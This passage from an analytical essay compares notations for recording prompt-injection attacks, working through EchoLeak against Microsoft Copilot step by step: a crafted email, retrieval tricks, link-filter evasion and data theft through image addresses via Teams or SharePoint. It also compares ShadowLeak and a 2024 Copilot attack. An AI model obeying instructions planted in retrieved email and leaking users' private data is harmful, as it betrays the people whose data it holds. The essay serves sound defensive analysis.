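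Another form of help affects step B. The attacker's email was long and repeated its instructions under headings on many different subjects, so that more of the employee's questions would lead Copilot to it. Ravia doesn't report how often this worked, but assumed figures show why it matters. Suppose an email on one subject has a 2% chance of coming up for any given question, and one with many headings has a 20% chance. If the employee asks 20 questions and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one retrieval is

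1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33% for one subject, and 1 − 0.80²⁰ ≈ 99% for many.

An analyst can put either figure at B. The tree itself won't explain the difference unless the analyst adds a note.

### A graph of conditions and steps

A condition-and-step graph needs more detail about what each step relies on. The table lists its contents.

| Step | Preconditions | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deliver the email | Outsiders can email the employee; the prompt-injection filter misses the instructions | Copilot can search the email |
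| 2. Retrieve the email | Copilot can search the email; the employee asks a question that matches it | The instructions are in Copilot's context |
| 3. Build the address | The instructions are in the context; private data is in the context; the model follows instructions in retrieved text | The answer contains an address with private data in it |
| 4. Show the answer | The answer contains the address; the link filter misses it | The address reaches the browser |
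| 5a. Send by link | The address reaches the browser; the employee clicks it | The attacker has the data |
| 5b. Send through SharePoint | The address reaches the browser; the browser loads images automatically; SharePoint is an approved site; a SharePoint service forwards requests; the employee has accepted the invitation | The attacker has the data |
| 5c. Send through Teams | The address reaches the browser; the browser loads images automatically; Teams is an approved site; a Teams service forwards requests | The attacker has the data |

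The routes are the same as in the tree, but step 3 now shows a composite that was hidden inside C in the tree. The attacker's instructions and the company's private data have to be in the same context, and neither causes the other.

The programmer Simon Willison calls a similar combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four parts because it separately counts the model's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text. Willison assumes this tendency, which is reasonable while nobody can reliably remove it.

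### The seven-component record

McHugh objects to the usual practice of documenting a prompt injection by copying out its text. Two attacks can have the same structure but no words in common, so he proposes describing each part of an attack by its function. His notation has five components for the injected material (the artefact) and two for its surroundings.

| Component | What it covers | EchoLeak |
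|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The harmless-looking content that transports the instructions | An email |
| Concealment | Whatever hides the instructions from people or filters | Wording that seems meant for the employee |
| Context-break | Whatever makes the model treat the next text as a new instruction | Separators between sections |
| Privilege escalation | A change in what the model is willing or able to do | Capability abuse |
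| Payload | What the instructions ask for | Extracting secrets |
| Delivery vector (surroundings) | How the material gets in | Indirect, by email and retrieval |
| Return channel (surroundings) | How the results get out | An image address, through Teams |

Most of these entries come from McHugh's record of EchoLeak. His record combines the carrier, concealment and context-break in a single cell, which mentions only the email and the separators. The concealment entry here comes from applying his labelling rules to Ravia's account. An additional persistence field records that the email stays in the mailbox.

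For privilege escalation, an analyst can record alignment bypass (defeating a model's refusals), capability abuse (misusing permissions the model already has), both or neither. McHugh records capability abuse for EchoLeak, while Zenity Labs lists "LLM Jailbreak" among its seven techniques because the email overrode Copilot's system instructions. They agree about what happened, but Zenity Labs defines a jailbreak more broadly.

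The record preserves order only within the payload, where an analyst lists the attacker's goals in sequence. EchoLeak has one goal, so its record contains no order. The versions that used a link or SharePoint would each need another record. The link filter and the list of approved sites share the return channel field, so the record doesn't show that the attacker had to get past both.

### The five compared

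The effort row counts the entries used for EchoLeak, because nobody seems to have timed analysts describing the same attack in all five notations.

| | Category labels | Kill-chain stages | Attack tree | Condition-and-step graph | Seven-component record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | No | Expected order only | Yes, with SAND | Yes, where one step needs another | Only among the attacker's goals |
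| Joint requirements | No | No | Yes, with AND or SAND | Yes | No |
| Alternative routes | No | No | Yes | Yes | One record per route |
| Probability | No | No | For each step, if known | For each step, if known | A range for the whole attack |
| Time | No | No | Can be added | Can be added | No |
| Effort | 3 to 7 labels | 4 stages | 7 steps | 7 steps, 20 preconditions | 7 components and persistence |
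| Counting across incidents | Easy | Easy, if analysts code stages alike | Hard | Hard, unless analysts name conditions alike | Fairly easy, if fields have fixed values |

### Which single fix would have stopped it?

The tree and the graph are best for this because both show the routes a fix would leave open. Blocking any one of A, B, C or D stops all three routes. Closing the Teams route stops the zero-click version but leaves the other two open, so a company working only on the last step would have to close E, F and G.

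The fix also has to remove the whole condition. Ravia found several ways of writing a link that Copilot's filter missed, so blocking only one of them would have left D possible. The label "prompt injection" draws attention to C, which is the hardest place to start. Based on the graph, a defender could instead start with the composite in step 3. If Copilot never combined outside emails with internal data, an attacker could not use the instructions to steal private data, but employees would lose some useful answers.

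Reddy and Gujral's table of eight defences shows what can go wrong when a notation leaves out the dependencies between parts of an attack. It lists each defence against six parts of the attack. Separating outside text from trusted text gets a tick for stopping Copilot from acting on the email's instructions, but a cross for stopping the zero-click theft. The theft needs Copilot to act on those instructions, so a defence that prevented this would also prevent the theft. The paper itself lists this kind of separation as something that could have blocked EchoLeak. A cross may mean only that the defence doesn't act directly on that part. The paper reports no experiments, so the ticks are predictions, even though one sentence attributes them to "our tests".

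### Is it the same attack as another?

The answer depends on which differences matter, and the seven-component record at least makes an analyst choose. McHugh treats two attacks as the same technique if they match on certain fields, whatever their wording. Two attacks make good comparisons:

- In February 2024, a researcher found that an email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that the user had to click the link and that Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.
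- ShadowLeak, from 2025, used an email with hidden text against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how the agent itself visited the attacker's address, so the request might never appear in the company's own logs.

| | EchoLeak | 2024 Copilot attack | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vector | Indirect, by email | Indirect, by email | Indirect, by email |
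| Privilege escalation | Capability abuse | Capability abuse | Capability abuse |
| Payload | Extract private data | Extract private data | Extract private data |
| Return channel, in words | Browser loads an image | User clicks a link | Agent visits an address |
| Return channel, as McHugh's code | `http` | `user` | `http` |

EchoLeak matches ShadowLeak and differs from the 2024 attack under McHugh's codes, if the context-breaks also match. But the version of EchoLeak with a clickable link would have the code `user`, so it would match the 2024 attack and count as a different technique from the famous version. The 2024 attack and EchoLeak have identical stages in the promptware kill chain.

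Willison considers EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia stresses that it was the first to need no particular action from the user. Both can be right, because Willison compares the general method and Ravia compares the last step. The graph is more useful to a defender than a yes-or-no answer about whether the attack is new, because it shows which fixes would also work against other attacks. A better link filter in Copilot would have helped against both Copilot attacks, but a browser's list of approved sites doesn't block requests sent from OpenAI's servers.

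### How common are such attacks?

Labels are the easiest to count because a program can apply them to a lot of text. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 prompt injections, roughly one per 100,000. They also cite a Google measurement showing that malicious injections on the web rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

These figures count planted text, which is only the first step of an attack like EchoLeak and does not mean that any data was stolen. In the public competitions that Damianakis and Psounis studied, about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective. The rate on real websites could be higher or lower.

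Even EchoLeak could be counted as one vulnerability, at least three demonstrated routes or, as far as Microsoft knows, no attacks on customers. Someone who relied on Aviatrix's status field would count a criminal attack that the official record doesn't support. Researchers could use graphs to count only the attacks that reached a particular step, but everyone would have to describe that step in the same way.

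### Would two analysts produce the same record?

There appears to be no published test in which analysts worked separately on the same AI incident and then compared their kill chains, trees or graphs. Damianakis and Psounis had people verify labels that a language model proposed, which is a useful check, but a person may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen. The labels also describe the text of an attack rather than its steps. McHugh gives rules to reduce disagreement but still expects analysts to differ about where one of the attacker's goals ends and the next begins.

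EchoLeak offers some informal evidence that assessors can describe the same attack differently. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 using the same scoring system. The copies of both records on GCVE show that they disagreed on whether the flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component and whether it harms data integrity. Microsoft rated the harm to integrity as low and the database rated it as none, while Ravia describes a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, although the attack only steals data. This isn't a controlled test, since the three had different purposes, but they were working from unusually clear facts.

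The closest formal evidence comes from ATT&CK. For *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), reviewers independently matched 44 techniques to security controls and disagreed 26 times, and a third author settled the differences. One technique can match many controls, so the 26 disagreements may involve fewer than 26 techniques. The task was easier in one respect than labelling an incident, because the reviewers already knew which techniques were involved.

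Choosing the technique is itself difficult. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) reports that choosing among 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques was the hardest part of building the dataset. Some tests avoid this difficulty by allowing only one answer. *CTIFoundry* (2026), which equips AI agents to analyse threat reports, includes a task with one correct technique for each passage, although a passage often describes several steps. Two analysts could agree on every answer in that task and still disagree about how the steps fit together.

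Longer records give analysts more chances to differ. If two analysts have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each entry, they will choose the same single label 90% of the time, fill in all seven components identically about 48% of the time (0.9⁷), and match on all 20 preconditions in the EchoLeak graph about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Requiring identical graphs would be too strict, though, because the same fixes can stop the attack in two different graphs. For example, one analyst might split step 4 into writing the answer and displaying it. A better test would give analysts the same incident and compare which fixes stop the attack in each graph.
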